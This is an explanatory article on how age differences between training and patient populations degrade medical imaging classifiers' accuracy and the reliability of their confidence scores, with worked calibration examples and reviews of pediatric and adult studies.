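# Age-related distribution shift in medical imaging classifiers and the reliability of their confidence scores

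## What are age shift and model confidence?

A medical imaging classifier is a program that takes an X-ray, scan or photograph and returns a diagnosis and its *confidence*, a number that expresses how probable the diagnosis is. Developers train and validate the classifier on past images, often mostly from adults, and hospitals then use it on any patient who needs an image. *Age shift* is a difference in age between the patients in those past images (the source population) and the patients on whom a hospital uses the classifier (the target population). Under age shift, the classifier's error rate can rise while the confidence it reports barely changes.

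Suppose a hospital has validated a chest X-ray classifier on adults. The classifier is then used on a two-year-old with a cough, and it reports an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) at 95%. The child's heart is normal, but young children's hearts fill more of the chest than adults' hearts do. The doctor sees the same 95% that would appear for an adult whose heart really is enlarged. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) describes a real but milder case, in which a commercial product intended for patients aged 19 and over marked cardiomegaly, at 56%, on the X-ray of a three-month-old boy whose heart was within the normal range.

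### From image to decision

An X-ray reaches the classifier as a grid of brightness values. A neural network passes these through many layers of weighted sums, with weights that training has fixed, and ends in one raw output, the *logit* z, which can be any number, positive or negative. A *sigmoid* function then squeezes the logit into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2.94 gives 0.95, and a logit of −2.94 gives 0.05. A classifier that must choose among several exclusive classes produces one logit for each class. The *softmax* function converts these logits to probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sets out both functions. Neither formula includes a check on whether the image resembles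 the training images, so an adult's scan, a toddler's scan and a photograph of a shoe all get a probability.

Turning a probability into a decision requires an *operating point*, the score above which the classifier reports a finding. The product that Shin and colleagues examined has an operating point of 15%, which the vendor set for adult X-rays. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Their example is surgery for ovarian tumours, where a common threshold is a 10% probability of cancer. Using that threshold means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one on a patient who has cancer. This reasoning holds only if one in ten patients with a score of 10% has cancer.

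So far the number has been a probability of disease. Confidence is something else: the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, write the conversion as follows, with t for the operating point:

confidence = p if p ≥ t, and 1 − p if p < t

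If a patient has a score of 0.05 for an enlarged heart, the classifier predicts "normal" with a confidence of 0.95. The toddler's false alarm, with a score of 0.95, has the same confidence. When t is 0.5, confidence is always between 0.5 and 1, but it can fall below 0.5 at other operating points. For example, at an operating point of 15%, the classifier reports a finding for a score of 0.20, with a confidence of only 0.20.

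*Mean confidence* is the average of this number over a set of images. Most patients in most settings do not have the disease, so mean confidence largely reflects how firmly the classifier rules it out. It can stay high regardless of changes in the few positive reports.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

The usual measures can be defined with an invented test. Two classifiers score the same 100 chest X-rays, 25 of which come from patients with an enlarged heart. Both sort the images into the same four groups, in the same order, and use an operating point of 0.5. They differ only in the scores they assign.

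| Images | With enlarged heart | Prediction | Predictions that are right | Calibrated classifier: score (confidence) | Overconfident classifier: score (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | enlarged | 90% | 0.90 (0.90) | 0.99 (0.99) |
| 20 | 12 | enlarged | 60% | 0.60 (0.60) | 0.95 (0.95) |
| 10 | 1 | normal | 90% | 0.10 (0.90) | 0.02 (0.98) |
| 60 | 3 | normal | 95% | 0.05 (0.95) | 0.01 (0.99) |

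Both classifiers flag 30 patients as having an enlarged heart, of whom 21 have the disease (true positives) and nine do not (false positives). Of the 70 patients they clear, 66 are healthy (true negatives) and four have the disease (false negatives). *Accuracy*, the share of all predictions that are right, is 87%. *Sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags, is 21 out of 25, or 84%. *Specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom it clears, is 66 out of 75, or 88%. A doctor reading a positive report will care most about the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, which is 21 out of 30, or 70%. As long as diseased and healthy patients each look the same as before, a change in how common the disease is affects accuracy and positive predictive value but not sensitivity or specificity.

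All four measures describe a classifier at one operating point, whereas the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every possible threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at each threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The table has 25 × 75 = 1,875 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.88 for both classifiers, because only the order of the scores matters.

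*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right. Guo and colleagues give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

The calibrated classifier in the table meets this condition in every row, and its mean confidence, 0.87, equals its accuracy. The overconfident classifier has the same accuracy but a mean confidence of 0.98. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is largest for the 20 images that it scores at 0.95. A doctor who trusted that score would expect one false alarm among them, but there are eight.

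The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses such gaps into one figure. It sorts the n predictions into bins Bₘ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The ECE is 0 for the calibrated classifier and 0.11 for the overconfident one. For the overconfident classifier, 0.11 is also the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, because every gap runs in the same direction. The two figures can differ. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.95, the other half 0.75, and 85% of each half are right, then mean confidence equals accuracy but the ECE is 0.10. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) warn in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that the usual estimates of calibration error are badly biased in small samples.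 They tend to be too high, so a test set with few children can make a classifier look worse calibrated for children than it is.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the outcome, which counts as 1 for disease and 0 for health. Lower scores are better. The calibrated classifier scores 0.095 and the overconfident one 0.121. Petersen and colleagues point out that the Brier score mixes ranking with calibration. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) notes another drawback, which is that the score's range depends on the prevalence of disease. A useless classifier that gave every patient the same probability, equal to the prevalence, would score 0.19 at a prevalence of 25% and 0.02 at a prevalence of 2%. Comparing Brier scores between age groups with different prevalence is therefore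 risky.

A model can rank patients well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100. The AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below any sensible threshold for extensive surgery. Petersen and colleagues describe a model that gives every diseased case a score just above 0.5 and every healthy case a score just below it. It classifies every case correctly, but with confidence close to 50%. They also describe a model that assigns everyone the average risk of the group, which makes it perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish between patients.

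Even a well-calibrated score needs careful interpretation when applied to a single patient. Guo and colleagues define calibration on the predicted class, while Flühmann and colleagues define it on the probability of disease. Calibrated disease probabilities guarantee calibrated confidence (at an operating point of 0.5), but calibrated confidence does not guarantee calibrated disease probabilities. For example, a classifier might make 100 positive and 100 negative predictions, all with a confidence of 0.9. If 80 of the positive predictions and all 100 of the negative ones are correct, 90% are correct overall and the confidence is calibrated, but a positive prediction is correct only 80% of the time.

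Averages over patients hide errors in the same way. A classifier may make 1,000 predictions at 0.95 confidence and get 950 right, yet be wrong about all 20 toddlers in the sample. Petersen and colleagues therefore ask for calibration within each group, meaning that among patients in a group with a risk score of r, a share r should have the disease. A stricter requirement is calibration for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call "strong" calibration and consider utopian.

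### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

"The patients are younger" is not yet a statistical description. Write X for the image, Y for the diagnosis, and Pₛ and Pₜ for probabilities in the source and target populations. The joint distribution of images and diagnoses factors in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves. The definitions below follow Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, except that they call prevalence shift "label shift".

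Under *covariate shift* the mix of images changes, but a given image still points to the same diagnosis with the same probability:

Pₛ(X) ≠ Pₜ(X), Pₛ(Y | X) = Pₜ(Y | X)

The thymus, for example, is a gland in the upper chest that is relatively large in young children. A radiologist can recognise a normal one from the image because it is soft and does not squeeze or displace the structures around it, according to *Intrathoracic tuberculous lymphadenopathy in children*, a guide to reading children's chest X-rays. But a classifier built from adults' X-rays has had little or no training on images of a large thymus, and *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* suggests that it could mistake one for an enlarged heart.

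Under *prevalence shift* the share of patients with the disease changes, but diseased cases look as they did before, and so do healthy ones:

Pₛ(Y) ≠ Pₜ(Y), Pₛ(X | Y) = Pₜ(X | Y)

Cardiomegaly appears in about 2% of the training images in *PediCXR* (2022), a collection of chest X-rays from children with a median age of about 1.7 years. It would be far more common in the data used to train a classifier at an adult heart clinic. By Bayes' rule, a borderline image is less likely to indicate disease in these children than in those adults, so the classifier's confidence scores would be too high for the children, and a larger share of its positive results would be false alarms.

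Under *concept shift* the same appearance comes to mean a different diagnosis:

Pₛ(Y | X) ≠ Pₜ(Y | X)

The inequality also holds under prevalence shift, as the Bayes argument showed, so the term is best kept for cases where the diagnostic rule itself has changed. Heart size is one example. Radiologists judge it by the cardiothoracic ratio, which is the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. Shin and colleagues give the normal range as below 50% for adults and below 60% for newborns, so a ratio of 55% is abnormal in an adult but normal in a newborn.

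That label is debatable. If X is the ratio alone, its meaning changes with age. If X is the whole image, a baby's proportions show that the patient is a baby, and a reader familiar with both populations could apply the right limit to each. The link from image to diagnosis would then be stable, and the problem would be the lack of babies in the training data. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, take roughly this view of differences in age, sex or ethnicity, at least for tasks where experts derive the label from the image. They call such a difference "population shift" and hold that a predictor carries over from one population to the other in principle, although nothing guarantees its performance on kinds of variation missing from training. Under either description, the practical result is the same when a classifier trained on adults is applied to a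 newborn.

A real change of age seldom fits just one of these definitions. Castro and colleagues imagine a model that outlines brain tumours, built mostly on scans of older patients. In a population with a different spread of ages, the size and look of the brain differ, and so does how common each type of tumour is. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, call such mixtures "compound" shifts. The toddler with the 95% score is another example. The X-ray contains a thymus and body proportions that are rare or absent in the adult data, the disease is less common at that age, and the limit for a normal heart may be different. The classifier's scores alone may not reveal which of these changes has occurred, because a change in the look of the images can affect the scores in much the same way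 as a change in prevalence. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) starts from this difficulty.

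## How well do adult-trained classifiers read children's images?

Classifiers trained on adults' images usually read children's images less well and tend to do worst on infants. The drop in performance varies widely between models, and it is small in some tests on older children. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays. It mostly covers how well classifiers rank cases and how often they make errors, because few researchers who tested them on children checked whether confidence still matched accuracy.

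### Eight models, one set of children

In the most systematic comparison for chest X-rays, *From Adults to Children* (October 2026), Inácio, Proença and Neves adapted eight image models to a diagnostic task using only adults' X-rays, then tested them on adults and on children. The adults' X-rays come from VinDr-CXR, a public collection from two hospitals in Hanoi, and the children's come from PediCXR, which is also Vietnamese. The two collections use different lists of diagnoses, so Inácio and colleagues reduced both to five labels: no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases. They computed an AUROC for each label and averaged the five.

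Two of the models, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, are conventional networks first trained to classify everyday photographs. The other six are *foundation models*, which developers train on very large general collections so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. CLIP and DINOv2 were first trained on everyday images, BiomedCLIP on images and text from the scientific literature, MedCLIP and BioViL-T on medical images and text, and RAD-DINO on chest X-rays without text.

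Inácio and colleagues adapted each model to three depths. *Linear probing* fits only a final layer, which has a few thousand adjustable numbers, and leaves the existing network unchanged. *Partial fine-tuning* also adjusts the last block of the network, and *full fine-tuning* adjusts all of it. The table gives the average AUROC on adults, then on children, with the drop in brackets (calculated before rounding).

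| Model | Linear probing | Partial fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.78 → 0.56 (0.21) | 0.81 → 0.63 (0.18) | 0.88 → 0.66 (0.22) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.74 → 0.47 (0.28) | 0.76 → 0.50 (0.26) | 0.75 → 0.51 (0.25) |
| CLIP | 0.73 → 0.53 (0.20) | 0.73 → 0.51 (0.22) | 0.82 → 0.69 (0.13) |
| DINOv2 | 0.83 → 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 → 0.73 (0.14) | 0.85 → 0.71 (0.14) |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.85 → 0.75 (0.10) | 0.86 → 0.74 (0.12) | 0.86 → 0.72 (0.14) |
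| MedCLIP | 0.92 → 0.79 (0.13) | 0.92 → 0.77 (0.15) | 0.92 → 0.77 (0.16) |
| BioViL-T | 0.81 → 0.39 (0.41) | 0.86 → 0.58 (0.27) | 0.88 → 0.68 (0.20) |
| RAD-DINO | 0.92 → 0.79 (0.13) | 0.92 → 0.80 (0.13) | 0.93 → 0.79 (0.14) |

All 24 combinations lost at least 0.10. RAD-DINO was the most stable, falling from about 0.92 on adults to about 0.79 on children regardless of how deeply the researchers adapted it. BioViL-T with linear probing fell from 0.81 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Three training runs gave almost the same number, so an unlucky run does not explain the drop. Inácio and colleagues note that BioViL-T is the only one of the six foundation models built on a convolutional network instead of a transformer, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining.

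Scores on adults were a poor guide to scores on children. With linear probing, BioViL-T's AUROC was slightly higher than DenseNet-121's on adults but 0.17 lower on children. Deeper adaptation raised the mean AUROC on children from 0.61 to 0.66 and then 0.69, but MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP did best on children with the least adaptation.

Inácio and colleagues did not measure calibration. Their closest measure is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value at a fixed threshold, here 0.5. For the fully fine-tuned RAD-DINO, F1 fell from 0.65 on adults to 0.25 on children, a much steeper fall than in AUROC. Some of that fall could be because the findings are not equally common in the two collections, since prevalence affects F1 but not AUROC.

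### Is it age, or the change of dataset?

Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the loss is due to age. Their adult and child X-rays come from different collections, which may also differ in equipment and imaging practice. The labelling differed too, since an adult training image counts as showing a disease if any one of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's X-ray. Some findings are also so rare among the children that their AUROC is unreliable, yet each label makes up a fifth of the average. Age probably explains a large part of the drops in the table, but the benchmark does not separate its effect from those of the other differences between the collections.

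A narrower experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained four classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, each on a different collection of mostly adult X-rays from Vietnam, Spain or the United States. For each classifier, they chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on a separate calibration set. They then tested the classifiers on X-rays of healthy children aged up to 10 from PediCXR (listed in the paper under its earlier name, VinDr-PCXR). None of these children had an enlarged heart, so every positive result was a false positive.

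The classifiers raised more false alarms on younger children, whichever collection they had learned from. After the researchers put the four classifiers' false-positive rates on a common scale, the correlation between rate and age was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfectly straight line. A correlation measures how regular a trend is, but not how steep. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a blog post by Lu, Hua and Erdman with the same title as the paper, puts the error rate at up to 50% for children aged 0 to 1. Among healthy adults, the classifiers showed no consistent trend with age.

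All the children in this comparison come from one collection. A difference between collections could raise the false-positive rate for every child, but it could not easily make the rate rise as age falls from 10 to birth. The cause must be something that changes with age, which could in principle be how radiographers take the images. Erdman and colleagues tested one version of this idea by adjusting the contrast of the children's images to match the adults', and the false-positive rates in younger children remained high.

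The experiment tested only healthy children, so it measures specificity but not how often the classifiers would miss an enlarged heart. The children also came from the same collection as those in the eight-model benchmark, so the two results are not fully independent.

### How few children the data contain

These errors probably arise in part because the public datasets that many classifiers learn from include hardly any young children. Erdman and colleagues show that even the adult collections with some children in them, such as PadChest and the NIH collection, have almost no infants.

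Their team also counted the children in public datasets more generally, and published the final version of this review in *Nature Health* in April 2026. According to AuntMinnie's trade news report *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, the review covered 203 datasets, 135 of which had usable ages. Those 135 datasets contain 512,608 patients, of whom 6,026 (1.2%) are children. Only five of the datasets consist entirely of children. Children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States, so their needing fewer scans does not fully explain the shortage.

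The ratio of adult to child images depends on the type of image. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), a summary from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the work, gives six adult images for each child's image in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT.

Hua, Heller and colleagues report in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, a poster on the same review, that a third of the datasets give no ages. In the 2025 version of their paper, Erdman and colleagues found 16 datasets that repackaged older ones. Eight of these drew on sources that listed ages, and all eight left the ages out. They also estimate that the 26 datasets behind MedSAM, a foundation model for outlining structures in medical images, include 14 children among 8,508 patients. Without ages, a developer cannot measure how well a classifier performs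 on children, even if the data include some.

The consequences may be greatest in poorer countries. Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, point out that pneumonia is still a leading cause of childhood death in low- and middle-income countries, where radiologists are scarce. An automatic reader of children's X-rays would help most there, but most existing systems were built with adult data from high-income countries.

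### The pattern under age two

Before these larger comparisons, researchers mostly tested one model at a time. Shin and colleagues ran their commercial adult product on 2,273 X-rays of patients up to 18 years old. Its results were correct for 87.5% of the X-rays, compared with the 97–99% that the vendor reported for adults. Excluding cardiomegaly, 238 X-rays still had incorrect results, and 81.5% of these were from children aged two or younger. The paper's numbers imply an error rate of roughly 25% for children up to two and about 3% for older patients. These figures may overstate the product's accuracy, because the radiologist could see its output when setting the reference diagnoses.

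Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, tried to improve transfer by cleaning up the adult data. They removed images with several tubes or cables over the lungs, had five trained readers review the pneumonia labels, and used only the chest region of each image. The AUROC for pneumonia still fell from 0.95 in adults to 0.82 in children aged one to five. The researchers considered this good enough to be useful, and the classifier ranked the children far better than chance. Its accuracy of 75% is less impressive, because 73% of the children in the test had pneumonia and always predicting pneumonia would have been almost as accurate.

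Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, reviewed 20 studies of this kind, covering X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone-density scans. By their count, all but two found that the programs performed worse in children, and performance dropped most in those aged two or younger. Many of the programs outline organs rather than make diagnoses. They are usually measured by the *Dice score*, which runs from 0 (no overlap with an expert's outline) to 1 (perfect overlap). One program that outlines the lungs on chest X-rays scored 0.95 on adults, 0.94 on patients aged 11 to 17, 0.83 on children aged 2 to 10, and 0.37 on children under two. Another program, which outlines organs on CT scans, scored 0.80 to 0.92 on adults and 0.07 to 0.65 on children up to two.

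A poor outline can lead to a wrong diagnosis. The lung-outlining program, for example, was the first step in a system for finding abnormal X-rays, so the later steps would have had to work with whatever it marked as lung.

The review also covers a 2024 study by Shin's group, which shows that an average over all children can hide a failure in the youngest. The commercial product had an AUROC of at least 0.97 in children overall for each of four findings, including pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung that can be an emergency. But at the adult operating point, it detected only half of the pneumothorax cases in children under two, and changing the operating point raised that only to 60%.

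Laborie and colleagues count only 16 separate groups of children across the 20 studies, and their tables suggest further overlap, so the results are not all independent. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues used the same 5,856 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou as an earlier study, in which an open-source model reached an AUROC of 0.74. Two of the CT studies used the same 359 scans. In several cases, the adult figure comes from a different publication with different patients, so the comparison has the same weakness as the eight-model benchmark. Laborie and colleagues also note that most diagnostic algorithms lose some performance on external data, whatever the patients' ages. This could account for part of the average loss, but it does not explain why classifiers perform so much worse on the youngest children than on teenagers in the same study.

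### Where performance holds up

Some adult-trained classifiers work well on older children. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that the product Shin and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.94 for any relevant finding in 958 children aged 2 to 14. The study's reference standard was better than Shin's because its radiologist read the X-rays in a separate session before the researchers assessed the software.

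Performance still varied with age. The AUROC was 0.96 for children aged 7 to 14 and 0.91 for those aged 2 to 6. At the adult operating point of 15%, sensitivity was similar in both groups (86% and 88%), but specificity was 90% in the older group and 74% in the younger. About one in four younger children without a relevant finding therefore got a false alarm, compared with one in ten older children. The adult operating point was a poor fit for the younger group despite the AUROC of 0.91.

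The children in this study were also relatively easy cases. The researchers excluded everyone under two and 42 poor-quality X-rays, for example those where the child had moved or twisted or where part of the chest was missing from the image. Such problems are common in small children. The study also had no adult comparison group, so it shows that the product performed well but not how much its performance dropped compared with adults.

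Laborie and colleagues describe two other tools that performed about as well in young patients as in adults. One classifies thyroid nodules on ultrasound as benign or malignant. It had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 in young patients with an average age of 15.5, close to the 0.92 to 0.94 in earlier adult studies. The other outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy, and it did equally well in children and adults as long as they lay in a standard position. The review's tables contain what looks like a third example, a program that outlines brain regions. It had a Dice score of 0.82 on children aged about two to four, higher than the 0.72 to 0.76 in tests on adults.

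Classifiers can still perform worse on patients who are close to adulthood. A different thyroid classifier, tested on patients with a median age of 17.5, had the same sensitivity as in adults (87%), but its specificity was 36%, compared with 52% in an earlier adult group.

### General-purpose chatbots

People can also ask ChatGPT and similar models to read an X-ray. These models are not adult-trained in the same sense, since their developers use enormous mixtures of material, but the available results for children are poor. Bulut and colleagues (2025), in *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 on X-rays of emergency patients with pneumothorax. The models were right in 70%, 57% and 65% of cases, respectively, in patients over 12, and in 21%, 21% and 12.5% in patients under 12.

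The gap is large, but the test is weak. The percentages would fit a group of only 24 children, with the three models giving five, five and three correct answers. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (2026) notes that Bulut and colleagues used a single prompt and had no control group of normal X-rays. Without that group, a model that reported a pneumothorax every time would have had a perfect score. Accuracy was also lower for small pneumothoraces than for large ones, so differences in size may explain part of the gap between age groups. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are now mainly a reason to test current models separately on children.

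### What is different about a child's image

Some of the errors follow directly from anatomy. Infants' relatively large hearts explain why false alarms for cardiomegaly increase as age falls. In the 2022 study by Shin and colleagues, the product detected 18 of the 20 enlarged hearts, but only 12% of its positive reports for cardiomegaly were correct. (The low number of children with the condition contributed to this.)

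The thymus causes similar errors. Shin and colleagues show an X-ray of a 17-month-old boy with pneumonia, which the product scored at 91% for consolidation (lung tissue in which fluid or other material has replaced the air). They also show an X-ray of a healthy four-month-old girl, whose normal thymus the product marked as a consolidation and a nodule, with a score of 88%. A doctor could hardly tell the sick child from the healthy one by the scores alone. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such confident errors happen.

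Other normal features of children can resemble disease. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* suggests that the product sometimes mistook the prominent lung vessels of children lying on their backs for fluid in the lungs. Laborie and colleagues mention that infants' lungs look triangular on an X-ray and that their diaphragm sits higher, which may be why adult lung outlines fit them badly. Growing children's vertebrae are often slightly wedge-shaped, which software for adults can report as a fracture.

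Small lesions lead to the opposite error, a missed finding. Laborie and colleagues describe a comparison of two programs that search CT scans for lung nodules, both set to allow two false positives per scan. An older program with hand-designed features found 84% of the nodules in adults and 68% in children, while a deep learning program found 96% in adults and 53% in children. The researchers attributed the lower detection rates in children to their smaller nodules, which averaged 5.4 mm, compared with 11.0 mm in adults.

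A commercial nodule detector gave a similar result in 30 patients aged 12 to 18. It found 39% of all nodules on thin-slice scans, and 68% once the researchers excluded nodules smaller than the software is meant to detect. These patients were nearly grown, so infant anatomy cannot be the cause. Even 68% is at the bottom of the 68–100% range in adult studies, so nodule size may not fully explain the low detection rate.

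Imaging conditions also change with age. Small children move and can't hold a deep breath, so their lungs look smaller and hazier. Radiographers also use less radiation for children, which can reduce contrast. There is little evidence that dose and contrast matter much. Matching the contrast of children's X-rays to that of adults' did not remove the false alarms for cardiomegaly. In another test of the commercial nodule detector, simulating scans at a quarter of the normal dose made no significant difference. But the detector found only about a quarter of the nodules at full dose, which left little room for it to get worse.

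Patient position seems to matter more than age. The head and neck program that did equally well in children and adults failed in both when patients lay face down or with the head turned, with Dice scores as low as 0 to 0.1 for some organs. Where children are more often in unusual positions, the effect of position could easily be mistaken for an effect of age.

Children also have diseases for which an adult product has no label. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* includes a 10-year-old with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, in the first rib. The product marked the right area, with a score of 73%, but it had no category for a bone tumour, so it labelled the area as consolidation, fibrosis and a nodule, which are lung findings that look similar on an X-ray.

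## What happens when adult patients are older or younger than those in training?

Adults of different ages look more alike on an X-ray than infants and adults do, but they differ in how often they are ill. Many conditions that imaging classifiers detect become more common with age. If a hospital's patients are younger than the training patients, a larger share of the classifier's positive results will be false alarms, even if it reads each image as well as before. A less obvious problem is that a classifier can estimate a patient's age from the image and use it as evidence for or against disease.

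### Rarer disease, more false alarms

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% at every age. It classifies the X-rays of 2,000 older patients, 30% of whom have the disease, and 2,000 younger patients, 5% of whom have it.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 600 | 100 |
| True positives | 510 | 85 |
| False negatives | 90 | 15 |
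| True negatives | 1,260 | 1,710 |
| False positives | 140 | 190 |
| Positive predictive value | 78% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 89.8% |

In the younger group more than two thirds of the positive reports are wrong, yet accuracy is slightly higher. This happens because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, with weights that depend on the prevalence π:

accuracy = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity

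When a disease is rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity and very little on how many cases the classifier finds. Suppose its sensitivity in the younger patients were only 70%, so that it missed 30 cases instead of 15. Accuracy would still be 89%, above the figure for the older group. A program that called every younger patient healthy would reach 95%. Moving to older patients lowers accuracy by about a point even if the classifier recognises sick and healthy patients as well as before. A difference in accuracy between age groups is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the classifier has become worse.

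Differences in real data are smaller than in this example but still matter. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from Boston, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) appears in 17.2% of images from patients under 60 and 29.8% from older patients. For cardiomegaly, the figures are 15.3% and 24.0%. With the sensitivity and specificity assumed above, a positive result for effusion would be right 64% of the time in the younger group and 78% in the older one.

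Age also accounts for some of the differences in prevalence between datasets. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) compared two of the most widely used chest X-ray collections, NIH ChestX-ray14 from Maryland and CheXpert from Stanford. Patients were aged 60 or over in 24% of the NIH X-rays and 55% of CheXpert's. Effusion appears in 11.9% of the NIH X-rays and 40.0% of CheXpert's. The researchers calculated CheXpert's prevalence for each combination of age group and sex, then averaged the results, weighted to match the NIH collection's mix of ages and sexes. By this method, age and sex explain about 25% of the gap between the collections for consolidation, 31% for cardiomegaly, 32% for effusion and 41% for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

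These percentages need caution because the paper gives two figures for CheXpert's adjusted prevalence of effusion. It is 31.1% in the main results but 39.2% in the table of confidence intervals, and with the second figure, age and sex would explain only about 3% of the gap. CheXpert also has only three X-rays of children, compared with more than 5,000 in the NIH collection, so the method has almost no data to reweight for that age group. With either figure, most of the gap has other causes. Badawy and colleagues suggest differences in how many patients were in hospital, how radiographers took the images and how software extracted the labels.

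Prevalence does not always rise with age. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, studied two mammography datasets, EMBED and one from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) competition. In the RSNA data, the share of positive mammograms rises from about 1% in women under 50 to 5% in women aged 80 and over. In EMBED, it is 28% in women under 40 and 2.3% in women in their seventies. The researchers suspect that EMBED over-represents high-risk young women who had a mammogram for a specific reason rather than as routine screening. The labels also differ, since EMBED counts a mammogram as positive if a radiologist found it suspicious, whether or not the woman turned out to have cancer.

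Across the six age groups in EMBED, positive predictive value closely followed prevalence, with a correlation of 0.97, although the unusual group under 40 probably accounts for much of that correlation. The absolute differences were modest, with values above 88% in nearly every group. Specificity was above 98%, and with so few false positives, a fall in prevalence lowers positive predictive value much less than it does in the example.

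### How age becomes evidence of disease

So far the classifier has treated a given image in the same way whatever the patient's age. A classifier that can infer age has a reason not to. By Bayes' rule,

odds of disease after seeing a sign = odds at that age × likelihood ratio of the sign

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the sign is in diseased patients than in healthy ones. Suppose that a faint shadow has a ratio of 4 at every age. Among the older patients in the table, the odds of disease are 30 to 70 before anyone looks at the image, and the shadow raises the probability to 63%. Among the younger patients the odds start at 5 to 95, and the same shadow raises the probability to only 17%.

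A classifier trained on both groups can learn to give these two scores. At a threshold of 0.5, it will then label every older patient with the shadow as diseased, including those who are healthy, and every younger patient with the shadow as healthy, including those who are diseased. It therefore over-diagnoses the disease at ages where it is common and under-diagnoses it at ages where it is rare.

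These scores are well calibrated as long as the link between age and disease stays the same. But suppose the classifier moves to a specialist clinic where 30% of the younger patients have the disease too. The correct probability for a young patient with the shadow is now 63%, but the classifier still gives 17%, so it predicts "healthy" with 83% confidence. Moving a mammography classifier between EMBED and the RSNA data would be a harsher test, because the link between age and a positive label runs in largely opposite directions in the two datasets.

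Researchers call this behavior a *shortcut*. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a shortcut as a correlation that is present in the data but has no real clinical basis. Age fits this definition imperfectly, since older people do have more heart disease. It is a shortcut here because the classifier uses the patient's apparent age instead of signs of the disease.

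Yang and colleagues provided much of the early evidence. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR to recognise effusion, cardiomegaly, pneumothorax and X-rays with no finding. They then froze each network and trained a new final layer to predict the patient's age group from its internal features. The new layer predicted age group well, which showed that the networks had encoded age without being trained to. The same networks' rate of missed diagnoses differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. For cardiomegaly, the difference was about 20 points.

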